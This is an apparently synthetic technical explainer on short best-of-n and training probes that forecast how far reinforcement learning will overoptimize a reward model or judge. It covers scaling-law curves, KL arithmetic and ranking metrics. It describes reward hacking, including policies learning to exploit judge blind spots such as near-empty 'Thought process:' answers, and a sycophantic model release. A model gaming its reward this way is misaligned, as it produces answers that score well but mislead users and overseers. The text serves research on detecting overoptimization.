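# Short probe optimization runs as forecasts of reward model exploitability

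## What a probe run is and what it is meant to forecast

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in the training of most large language models. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a set of prompts, a scoring system grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A simple program can often grade arithmetic or code, but not essays, advice or summaries, so developers have another model grade those. This model, called a judge, may be a reward model, which has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers to output a single number, or a general language model with grading instructions in its prompt.

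Judges make mistakes, and long training against a judge tends to produce answers that score well but are bad, which is usually called reward hacking or overoptimization. The surest way to find out how badly a given judge will fail is to train a policy against it and look at the result, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as prohibitively expensive. A probe is a brief, cheaper optimization or sampling run that a team does before the full run to try to forecast how the full run would go. The idea goes back at least to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which proposed assessing an automatic metric by optimizing against it and asking people whether the resulting answers are good.

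### Why training changes which errors matter

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that many language model judges, when comparing a response with a reference solution, will pass a response that consists only of a colon or the words "Thought process:". Such a judge may still grade ordinary answers very well, because they almost never take this form. A static audit, which tests the judge on a fixed set of answers with no optimization, will then show high accuracy unless the auditors thought to include such responses.

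Training removes that protection. The policy samples its answers at random, and eventually one may be little more than "Thought process:". The judge rewards it, the algorithm makes it more likely, and the next batch contains a few more, which are also rewarded. An answer the policy once gave one time in a thousand can become its usual reply. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes training as amplifying a judge's blind spot in this way, from a difference of degree in the judge to a rule in the trained model.

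A policy can learn to exploit only some of a judge's errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, separates random errors from systematic ones. Suppose a judge randomly accepts 10% of bad answers and rejects 20% of good ones. A good answer is then rewarded 80% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, so the average advantage of being right shrinks from 1 to 0.7. This slows learning, but the policy cannot learn to trigger the errors because they are random. A systematic error depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or opening words, which a policy can learn to produce. Gupta and Joshi count a false positive (a bad answer that the judge accepts) as exploitable only if the policy can produce the triggering property often enough for training to reinforce it. They suspect that static audits understate the danger for this reason, though they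 say nobody has measured the shortfall directly in reinforcement learning.

### Two scores, a gap and a distance

The proxy score is the score from the judge that the policy optimizes. The gold score comes from a measure that the team trusts more and keeps out of training, such as human raters or a program that checks final answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters because human labels were too expensive at the volume they needed. A gold measure can still be wrong. *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions with the help of a web browser, checked its reward model against a second one and predicted that enough optimization would mislead the second one too.

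In *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training, Lambert describes how an overoptimized run usually looks: the training reward keeps climbing while outside measures of quality peak and then decline. Overfitting can be detected by testing the model on fresh examples, where it does worse than on those it has seen. An overoptimized policy still earns a high training reward on fresh prompts, so detecting the problem takes a different measure, and that measure has to cover the behavior that has gone wrong. By Lambert's account, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 that validated nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. Its offline benchmarks had looked good, but none of the pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy.

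Gao and colleagues read the difference between the two scores, called the proxy–gold gap, as a sign of how far the policy exploits the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias term and random noise. It defines reward hacking as a rise in the average bias term during training while average true quality stays flat or falls.

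Exploitability is then the extent to which optimization against a judge raises its score without raising true quality, for a given policy and a given amount of optimization. Both conditions matter. A judge that passes colons is perfectly safe with a policy that never writes one, and a policy that writes one occasionally may do no harm in fifty steps and a great deal in five hundred. (Wang and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the speed at which a policy amplifies a bias once it has found it.)

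To say how much optimization has taken place, most of this literature uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the optimized policy and the starting policy, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Its definition is the average, over answers y that the optimized policy gives, of

log [ probability of y under the optimized policy / probability of y under the starting policy ].

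KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a special case in which one samples from the starting policy until an answer lands in a chosen set. The KL divergence of this procedure is −log p, where p is the set's probability under the starting policy. Restricting a policy to its best 1% of answers therefore gives a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, and 10 nats corresponds to roughly one answer in 22,000.

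KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, but not in which direction. Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare different optimization methods. A policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting either score, and a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour while adding very little KL. KL is still a usable measure within a single method.

Feature drift, the simplest thing to track, is the change in measurable properties of the answers during optimization, such as their length, their use of headings, and the share that praise themselves. Drift alone does not prove exploitation, since better answers may also be longer. But measuring it requires no gold score, and when the gap between proxy and gold scores is widening, drift helps identify the likely cause.

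### The procedure

Probes differ a good deal in detail and in price. Most of them follow the same outline.

1. Choose the starting policy and a sample of the prompts that the full run will use. A different model, or easier prompts, may bring out different flaws.
2. Optimize a little. The team can pick the best of several sampled answers, train for a few dozen steps, or carry out whole runs on a smaller model. The lightest probes skip optimization altogether and only examine what the starting policy already writes.
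3. Score the answers with the judge and with the gold measure, at several levels of optimization, including none.
4. Count the features that seem likely to drift.
5. Extrapolate from these readings to the length and scale of the full run, with a fitted curve, a simple rule or a simulator.
6. Decide whether to train as planned, stop earlier, switch judges, or repair the judge and probe again.

Most of the risk comes from the fifth step, which assumes that the same factors govern the early part of optimization and the rest. A probe alone cannot test this assumption.

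### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the starting policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the one the judge scores highest becomes the output. No weights change. Raising n applies more optimization pressure, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) explains why this eventually does harm. A reward model approximates true quality on typical answers, but as n grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be an atypical answer whose high score may rest on a spurious correlation. Because only the order of the scores matters, the same probe can be run on judges that use different scales without converting their scores.

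The method also has a known distance from the starting policy, or nearly so. The usual formula, which *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives in a footnote, is

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The formula log n − (n−1)/n can be derived by ranking all possible answers to a prompt by proxy score and giving each a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single random draw has a uniform percentile. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), which puts more weight near the top. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning answers gives the formula.

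| n | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

The growth is slow. Going from 1,000 answers per prompt to 60,000 takes sixty times as much sampling and adds only about four nats. Best-of-n therefore suits light optimization, and forecasts for heavier optimization have to rely on extrapolation, for instance along the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted.

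*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, and the judge prefers one of them. Even if the best-of-n policy gave the preferred output every time, it would be only log 2, about 0.7 nats, from the original model, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely single answer is far below 1. This is usually true for long answers, since the policy almost never writes the same one twice, but may well not be true for a policy that replies with a single number.

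A naive best-of-n probe is wasteful. To estimate the gold score at n = 64 it draws 64 answers, keeps one and discards the other 63, and it starts afresh for n = 32. Appendix I of *WebGPT* sets out a better way. Draw one pool of N answers per prompt, sort it from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and take a weighted sum of the gold scores in which the i-th answer has weight

C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n).

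C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The pool contains C(N, n) different groups of n answers, and the i-th answer ranks highest in a group exactly when the other n−1 members all come from the i−1 answers below it. The weighted sum is therefore the average result of best-of-n selection over every possible group of n answers in the pool. It gives an unbiased estimate, and the same pool can be used for every n up to N.

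For a small example, take a pool of N = 4 answers. In ascending order their proxy scores are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and their gold scores are 2, 5, 9 and 4. The judge's favourite, in other words, is a rather poor answer. With n = 2 there are C(4, 2) = 6 pairs. The lowest answer wins none of them, the next wins one, the third wins two and the top answer wins three, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The estimated gold score is (5 + 2·9 + 3·4)/6 = 35/6, or about 5.8. The same weights applied to the proxy scores give 46/6, about 7.7. Repeating the sum for the other values of n yields a whole curve from four answers:

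| n | Proxy score | Gold score | Proxy–gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The proxy score climbs throughout, while the gold score rises and then falls. The estimates are unbiased but can still be imprecise. At n = N, all the weight is on one answer, so each prompt contributes a single gold score, and a team needs many prompts to estimate the right-hand end of the curve reliably.

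### Probes that train the policy

Other probes do change the weights, usually with one of two algorithms.

In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy samples answers, the judge scores them, and the update favours answers that did better than expected. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version, but many small updates can still move it far from where it started. The standard setup, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), therefore adds a separate penalty on KL divergence from a fixed reference model.

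Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, an answer the judge accepts gets an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted, but only about 0.35 if it is one of seven. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, point out that on a hard prompt, where honest attempts mostly fail, an exploit that the judge accepts may be the only rewarded answer in its group, in which case the update pushes strongly towards it.

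### Four things to forecast

The experiments in this field forecast four different things, and success at forecasting one is weak evidence of success at forecasting the others. "Will this judge hold up?" is therefore too vague a question to test with a probe.

The most ambitious target is the gold-score curve, which shows how true quality changes as optimization continues, including where it peaks and how far it drops. Gao and colleagues set out to predict this curve. A team that wants to know how long it can safely train needs a roughly accurate one.

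To help choose between candidate reward models, a probe only has to rank them correctly, not forecast each one's curve. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) condenses each reward model's best-of-n curves into one number and compares the models by it. If a probe overstates every model's losses by half, the ranking stays the same, but a forecast of the curve would be badly wrong.

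A team that wants to repair its judge would want to know which flaw the policy will exploit first. To estimate this, Lyu and colleagues multiply propensity, which is how often the starting policy produces a given exploit pattern, by the false-positive rate, which is how often the judge accepts that pattern as a good answer. The product is the pattern's exposure. Suppose each training step uses 256 answers. A pattern with a propensity of 1% and a false-positive rate of 60% will earn about 1.5 rewards per step at first. One with a propensity of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 90% will earn about 0.2, although it fools the judge more reliably. Exposure does not measure how much an exploit will eventually reduce quality.

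The last forecast target is the onset of exploitation, the first training step at which exploitation passes a stated threshold. Each study sets its own threshold. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. It forecasts a probability distribution over steps because repeated runs with identical settings reach that point at different times. Lyu and colleagues require one pattern's share of wrong but accepted answers to rise five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive evaluations. Wang and colleagues require both the proxy–gold gap and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the exploit to cross set levels. Onset steps are therefore not comparable across these studies. Best-of-n sampling cannot supply an onset on its own because it has no training steps. It can indicate roughly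 how many nats of optimization a judge can withstand, but converting nats to steps requires knowing how fast the full run will move the policy.

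## Predicting 60,000 samples from 1,000: the 2022 overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues were the first to use a formula to forecast the results of heavy optimization from light optimization. They wanted to know whether a gold-score curve fitted to the early part of optimization still holds as optimization continues.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project as the gold model, which stood in for human raters. The policy wrote pairs of answers, the gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring answer counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The team held back a tenth of them for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Each proxy approximates the gold model imperfectly, much as an ordinary reward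 model approximates human raters.

The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments and had already learned from human demonstrations to follow instructions. The team optimized it against each proxy, once with best-of-n sampling and once with PPO. They set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all the PPO runs, so only PPO's own limit on the size of each update slowed the policy's drift from its starting point. They then shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold score of 1 means one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

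The design measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that errors in two reward models may be correlated, in which case the results might not carry over to human raters.

### Two formulas and their peaks

The formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL grows roughly with the square of a small change to the policy. For best-of-n sampling the gold score is

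R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, with different values for each judge and method. Broadly, α determines the early gains and β determines how fast overoptimization reduces them.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β), so the peak lies at

KL = α²/(4β²), with a gold score of α²/(4β).

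The gold score peaks at a distance of α/(2β), which a caption in the paper mistakenly gives as the maximum gold score. By symmetry, the score returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL.

The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β log d − β. This is zero when log d = α/β − 1, which puts the peak at

KL = e^(2(α/β − 1)), with a gold score of β·e^(α/β − 1).

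The gain is gone at d = e^(α/β), about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

Gao and colleagues tentatively explain why the formula has two terms. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then selecting for a high proxy score selects for quality and noise in proportion to their variances. When the variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score raises the gold score by half a point. In this model, the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls, so the observed fall needs another cause.

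"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of β to optimization pushing the policy towards answers unlike those the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. If this explanation is right, a short probe will measure β poorly, because the reward model can still grade most of the probe's answers accurately.

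For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, a single α fit every proxy size, and only β had to vary. A team could therefore measure several small proxies and estimate the peak for a larger one. The trends were less regular when the amount of preference data varied, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

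### The extrapolation test

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula before they had any data past n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then drew up to 60,000 answers per prompt, which took them to about 10 nats. The curves they had fitted to the original range predicted the new gold scores well.

The extrapolation from 1,000 to 60,000 samples was shorter than it looks, because d, the variable in the formula, rose only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. The result is also an average over many prompts, and single prompts can look quite different. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34, while the best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. A probe that used only a few such prompts would not have produced a usable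 curve.

The evidence for reinforcement learning is weaker. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to the low-KL part of each run and extended it to higher KL, but they had chosen the formula after seeing all the runs, so this was a retrospective check. The formula also has infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably wrong near the origin, where measurements from a short training probe would fall. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which removes the infinite slope, but the new formula extrapolated substantially worse. Power laws needed an extra parameter, and the best fits had exponents so small that they nearly reproduced the logarithm.

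Proxy scores were harder to predict than gold scores. They grow roughly in proportion to d, but the best-of-n curve bends slightly, so a straight line fits it poorly. Extrapolating proxy scores with the gold-score formulas gave predictions that were systematically too low. A team can therefore forecast the gold score fairly well and still underestimate the proxy–gold gap.

Different formulas can also fit the same data about equally well, so a good fit does not show which one is right. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape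 of the best-of-n formula, did about equally well.

Two formulas that agree over the measured range can diverge soon after it. Suppose a reinforcement learning curve has α = 1 and β = 0.4, and a parabola through the origin meets it at d = 1.5 and d = 3. Between those points, or from about 2 to 9 nats, the curves never differ by more than 0.06. Yet the parabola peaks at 9 nats and the original curve at 20. At 36 nats, the parabola has lost nearly all its gain, with a gold score of 0.04, while the original curve still gives 1.70.

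### Two invented judges that look healthy at n = 16

Even with the right formula, a forecast depends on how accurately the probe estimates β. As a made-up example, suppose two judges follow the best-of-n formula exactly, both with α = 1, but β is 0.25 for judge A and 0.15 for judge B.

| | Judge A (β = 0.25) | Judge B (β = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score at n = 16 (1.8 nats) | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| Gold score at n = 1,000 (5.9 nats) | 0.95 | 1.54 |
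| Gold score at n = 60,000 (10.0 nats) | 0.66 | 1.66 |
| KL at the peak | 4.0 | 11.1 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Approximate n at the peak | 150 | 180,000 |

At n = 16, both judges have produced large gains in gold score, and neither curve has turned down. But judge A has already reached 90% of its maximum gain, while judge B has reached less than two thirds. A team that checked only whether the gold score was still rising would approve both.

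Fitting the formula does better. Dividing it by d gives R/d = α − βd, a straight line with slope −β, so readings at two values of n are enough to estimate β. For judge B, the true gold scores are 0.70 at n = 4 and 1.08 at n = 16. Suppose the team gets the first right but reads the second 0.02 too high. The line then gives a β of about 0.12 and a peak at 15.7 nats. If the second reading is instead 0.02 too low, β is about 0.18 and the peak is at 8.4 nats. These peaks correspond to roughly 18 million and 12,000 answers per prompt, respectively.

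An error of 0.02 is smaller than the standard error of a plain average over 1,000 independent answers, which is about 0.03 when gold scores are scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The forecast of the peak's height is less sensitive to such an error, and ranges from 1.48 to 1.94 around the true 1.67.

Readings at larger n make the forecast much less sensitive to error. If the team pairs a reading at n = 4 with one at n = 1,000, and the second has the same error of 0.02, the forecast peak stays between 10.5 and 11.8 nats. With the pooled estimator from *WebGPT*, the only extra work is drawing and scoring a larger pool.

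The reinforcement learning formula is more sensitive to error because α/β appears in an exponent. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at 20 nats. Lowering β by 10% moves it to 35 nats, and raising β by 10% moves it to 13. For judge B under best-of-n, the same errors would move the peak from 11.1 nats to 13.7 or 9.2.

### Why equal KL does not mean equal optimization

The KL at which the gold score peaks under best-of-n sampling is the wrong place to stop reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize it. A team that saw a best-of-n peak at 4 nats and stopped PPO there would probably miss much of the available gain.

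The KL of best-of-n sampling grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning updates build on one another, and without a KL penalty, their KL grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. If a run has moved 1 nat after 50 steps, that pattern would put it near 100 nats after 500. Reaching 100 nats by best-of-n sampling would take about 10^44 answers per prompt.

Both methods can be compared with an ideal policy, the one with the highest average proxy score among all policies at a given KL from the starting policy. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(λr), where r is the proxy score and λ sets the strength of optimization, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Nobody can sample from it exactly, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible answer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink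 Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a close substitute, which is best-of-n with n drawn at random as one plus a Poisson-distributed number. When proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as percentiles are, the substitute needs at most 0.007 nats more KL than the ideal policy to reach the same average proxy score.

So a procedure that is barely more than best-of-n comes very close to what KL-regularized reinforcement learning is supposed to produce, but real training runs do worse. Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n beat such training on the trade-off between win rate and KL. This is most likely because much of the KL in real training comes from changes that the judge does not reward, not because the objective is flawed. In an online discussion of their paper, Gao and colleagues said they had used KL mostly because earlier work did.

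The relation between gold score and proxy score transfers better from best-of-n to reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues plotted one score against the other, leaving KL out, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike. This makes sense because both methods work by raising the proxy score, and the comparison leaves out changes that do not affect it. The proxy score is also available throughout a training run without extra computation. A team could note the proxy score at which the gold score peaked under best-of-n and treat that value as a warning level during training.

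A best-of-n probe would give a rough warning of how reinforcement learning will behave. Early in training, reinforcement learning had the larger proxy–gold gap, meaning that it needed a higher proxy score to reach a given gold score. Later, it peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n did. The probe would therefore underestimate both the early gap and the peak gold score.

Training settings matter too. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL without measurably improving the gold score, which widened the gap between them. The penalty affected the gold score much as stopping early did, though the team suspected that this result was sensitive to their settings. Forecasting when a run will reach the warning level also requires forecasting the proxy score, which was hard to fit well.

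### Later tests of the curves

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the pattern with openly available models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The gold scores came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. As before, gold scores rose and then fell, and larger proxies and more training data helped.

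To see the fall under best-of-n sampling, however, they had to make the reward models worse by flipping 25% of the preference labels in the reproduction. Overoptimization was otherwise hard to observe within their sampling budget, even though they went up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring the answers for 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 hours on A100 GPUs. The noise was also meant to be realistic, since human annotators often disagree about as much.

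A weak probe can therefore wrongly suggest that the judge is safe. If the gold score is still rising at 8.4 nats, the peak lies at a higher KL, but the probe cannot show how much higher, and PPO may well reach it. Most of the PPO runs that Coste and colleagues plotted stayed below a KL of 150, which is still far beyond what best-of-n can reach. They estimated KL differently for PPO, so the two scales do not match exactly. A curve that has not yet bent measurably also contains almost no information about β. Such a probe supports only a lower bound on the safe amount of optimization for that method.

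The same experiments show why a team should probe the particular reward model it plans to use. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data with identical settings, changing only the random seed, which affected the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Some overoptimized under best-of-n sampling and others did not. The model with the highest validation loss, apparently the worst of the five, was among those that did not. Gao and colleagues had guessed that reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust, and found weak evidence for it. Their smooth trends across model sizes may be misleading for an individual reward model even if they describe the average well.

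Probing with a smaller policy than the final one would save money, and the 2022 results offer some evidence that it could work. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same small proxy. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They acknowledged that two policy sizes are weak evidence for a general rule.

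Newer results are less encouraging. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative writing policies using language model judges that compared pairs of stories. One 4-billion-parameter judge reasoned in writing before each verdict. When trained against this judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold rating near step 130, and a 4-billion-parameter policy near step 320. Policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked only near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps.

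Here a probe with the smallest policy would have found no serious trouble over a span in which the largest policy was mostly past its peak. This result does not directly contradict the earlier one from Gao and colleagues, because Raychev and colleagues counted training steps instead of measuring KL and used a different training algorithm. With a judge of the same size that gave its verdict directly, larger policies simply reached higher gold ratings. Raychev and colleagues did not fit a law in KL or make out-of-sample predictions, so their work is a reason not to assume that policy size is irrelevant, but it provides no way to correct for it.

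These curves are all smooth, so they would not fit a judge whose exploitation begins abruptly. Gao and colleagues cautioned that their laws might fail once models are capable enough to actively manipulate a judge. Kim, Kang and colleagues later built their ranking score from the area between best-of-n curves.

### A ceiling set by the preference data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a different law in September 2026. Their starting point was that the 2022 formulas have no explicit place for the amount of preference data behind a judge. In their law, the gain in gold score that a policy can attain grows in proportion to

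√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence.

They derive it from a simple model with a large stock of possible answers, whose gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a randomly chosen fraction p of the answers is relevant. The preference data consist of M compared pairs, chosen without knowledge of the scores.

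The smaller of two limits then caps the policy's expected gain. First, a policy that stays within K nats of the starting policy can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and about 2pM of those will be relevant to a given prompt. Nothing is known about any other answer, so choosing one brings no expected gain. The best policy therefore picks the best of the known, relevant answers, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The paper also proves that, with suitable data and a suitable proxy, the gain can come within a constant factor of the bound.

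For small K, the law agrees with the 2022 best-of-n curve, since both rise in proportion to √KL. Beyond K ≈ log(pM), the new law levels off, while the 2022 curves fall. The new law describes the best attainable gain, not the gain of a policy that keeps optimizing an imperfect proxy. Aouad and colleagues accept that such a policy eventually loses gold score, so they recommend a KL budget of about log(pM), but their law has no term for how steep the loss is.

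Their experiments test the height of the peak. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to provide gold scores, and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and recorded the highest average gold gain that best-of-n sampling reached at any n.

For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A statistical test could not distinguish between the two logarithmic forms for that proxy, but it favoured √log M for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels.

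None of these experiments involved a trained policy. The team checked their results with a second method, the ideal reweighting by e^(λr), but applied it to the same pools of sampled answers. The best-of-n curves end at about 8 nats because they use at most 8,192 answers. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the range that long reinforcement learning covers.

The new law is most useful to a forecaster before any probe has run. It suggests that extra preference data raise the achievable peak very slowly. In the bound with p = 1, where every answer is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%. The law also suggests a rough KL budget. With the 90,000 comparisons Gao and colleagues used for training, the data limit takes over at about 12 nats if p = 1, and at about 7.5 nats if only one answer in a hundred is relevant. A team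 would have to guess p, because it is an idealization of how well preference data generalize from one prompt to another.

The law cannot replace the older curves for estimating how much harm training too long does. Under the 2022 formula, the entire gain from optimizing against judge A is gone by 16 nats of best-of-n optimization, and beyond that the optimized answers are worse than the starting policy's. Treating the ceiling as a forecast would miss this decline and suggest that training past the peak only wastes compute.

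## Ranking fourteen reward models by a best-of-n probe

A team choosing between reward models needs to know which will train the best policy. In 2025, Kim and colleagues ranked 14 public reward models with a best-of-n probe, then checked the ranking against a smaller best-of-n test and PPO training.

### One number per reward model

The ranking rests on a number γ, which Kim and colleagues call the degree of overoptimization. It compares two curves. The proxy curve, g, shows the average gold score of the reward model's best-of-n picks as n increases. The gold curve, f, shows what happens when the gold measure does the picking as well, which is the best that such selection can achieve. Both curves are fits of the 2022 best-of-n formula, x(α − βx), where x is the square root of the KL divergence. Then

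γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx,

where k is the largest distance measured.

Both curves are measured in gold score, so γ is not the same as the proxy–gold gap. The paper's main text is vague about what the proxy curve plots. The definition used here comes from its appendix and fits the published values, which are close to 1 for nearly useless reward models. The gold measure's picks always score at least as high as any others, so γ is essentially the share of the attainable gain that the reward model misses. At 0, the reward model picks as well as the gold measure, and at 1, it does no better than random picking.

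For an invented example, let k = 2.4, f(x) = x(1 − 0.1x), and g(x) = x(0.8 − 0.25x) for a judge C. The area under x(α − βx) from 0 to k is αk²/2 − βk³/3. That comes to 2.42 for the gold curve and 1.15 for judge C, so

γ = (2.42 − 1.15) / 2.42 = 0.52.

A judge D with g(x) = 0.4x has the same area under its curve, 1.15, and so the same γ, 0.52. Under judge C, the gold score peaks at 0.64 after 2.6 nats and falls to 0.48 by the end of the measured range. It would lose its whole gain by about 10 nats. Under judge D, the gold score rises throughout the range and ends at 0.96. Judge C is exploitable and judge D is only weak, even though they have the same γ. Despite its name, γ measures how much a reward model helps over a given range, and a low value does not rule out a later fall in the gold score.

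### How well γ predicted best-of-64 and PPO

Kim and colleagues chose mathematics because a correct final answer is a clear standard of quality. Nine of their reward models give one score to a whole answer. The other five are process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Two policies wrote the answers: MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, which specializes in mathematics, and the general-purpose Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The problems came from MATH500, a standard set of 500, and the probe went up to n = 1,024, or 5.9 nats. The team calculated γ with two gold measures, first the accuracy of the final answer and then the scores of the process reward model that had done best at picking among 64 answers.

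In both versions γ correlated strongly with the accuracy of best-of-64 sampling, on MATH500 and on 390 translated problems from the Chinese college entrance exam. It also correlated with accuracy after PPO, with an r² above 0.7. (An r² of 0.7 means that a straight line in one quantity accounts for 70% of the variation in the other.)

The best-of-64 result is much weaker evidence than the PPO result. Best-of-64 accuracy is a point on the proxy curve, so the test on MATH500 is predicting one point of a curve from the area under it. The test on the exam problems uses different questions but the same policy, reward models and selection method. With the Mistral policy, the 14 reward models rank in the same order by γ as by best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500, except for one model.

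PPO is a real test because it changes the policy's weights. Limited compute restricted the PPO runs to ten of the reward models with the Mistral policy and nine with the Llama policy. For each policy, the rank correlation between γ and the PPO results, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.87, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The three reward models with the lowest γ were also the three best for training the Mistral policy.

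The PPO results lie close together, however. With the Mistral policy they range from 26.0% to 30.2%, while best-of-64 accuracy for the same ten reward models ranges from 26.2% to 56.2%. An accuracy near 28% on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points, so neighbours in the PPO ranking could easily swap places. The training was also fairly gentle, with two passes over 30,000 problems and a KL penalty. The results therefore measure how much each reward model helped over a moderate run, but don't show how badly each would fail in a long one.

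The two gold measures are not independent for the Llama policy, so the Llama results are best counted as one test. The ratio between the two versions of γ is 0.567 for 12 of the 13 reward models other than the one that served as gold. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to give the same ratio so often.

### Fixed answers in place of sampling

Because measuring γ takes many judge calls, Kim and colleagues looked for a static benchmark that would give similar results. Earlier work had cast doubt on the usual measure, pairwise accuracy, which is how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers.

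In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data but flipped a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model served as the gold measure for the other nine, the proxies, which gave 90 pairs. They optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each proxy and divided the gain in gold score by the gain from optimizing against the gold model directly. The rank correlation between this ratio and the proxy's pairwise accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. They call the relationship weak because reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell under best-of-n optimization, but with another it fell under nearly every proxy, including some of similar accuracy.

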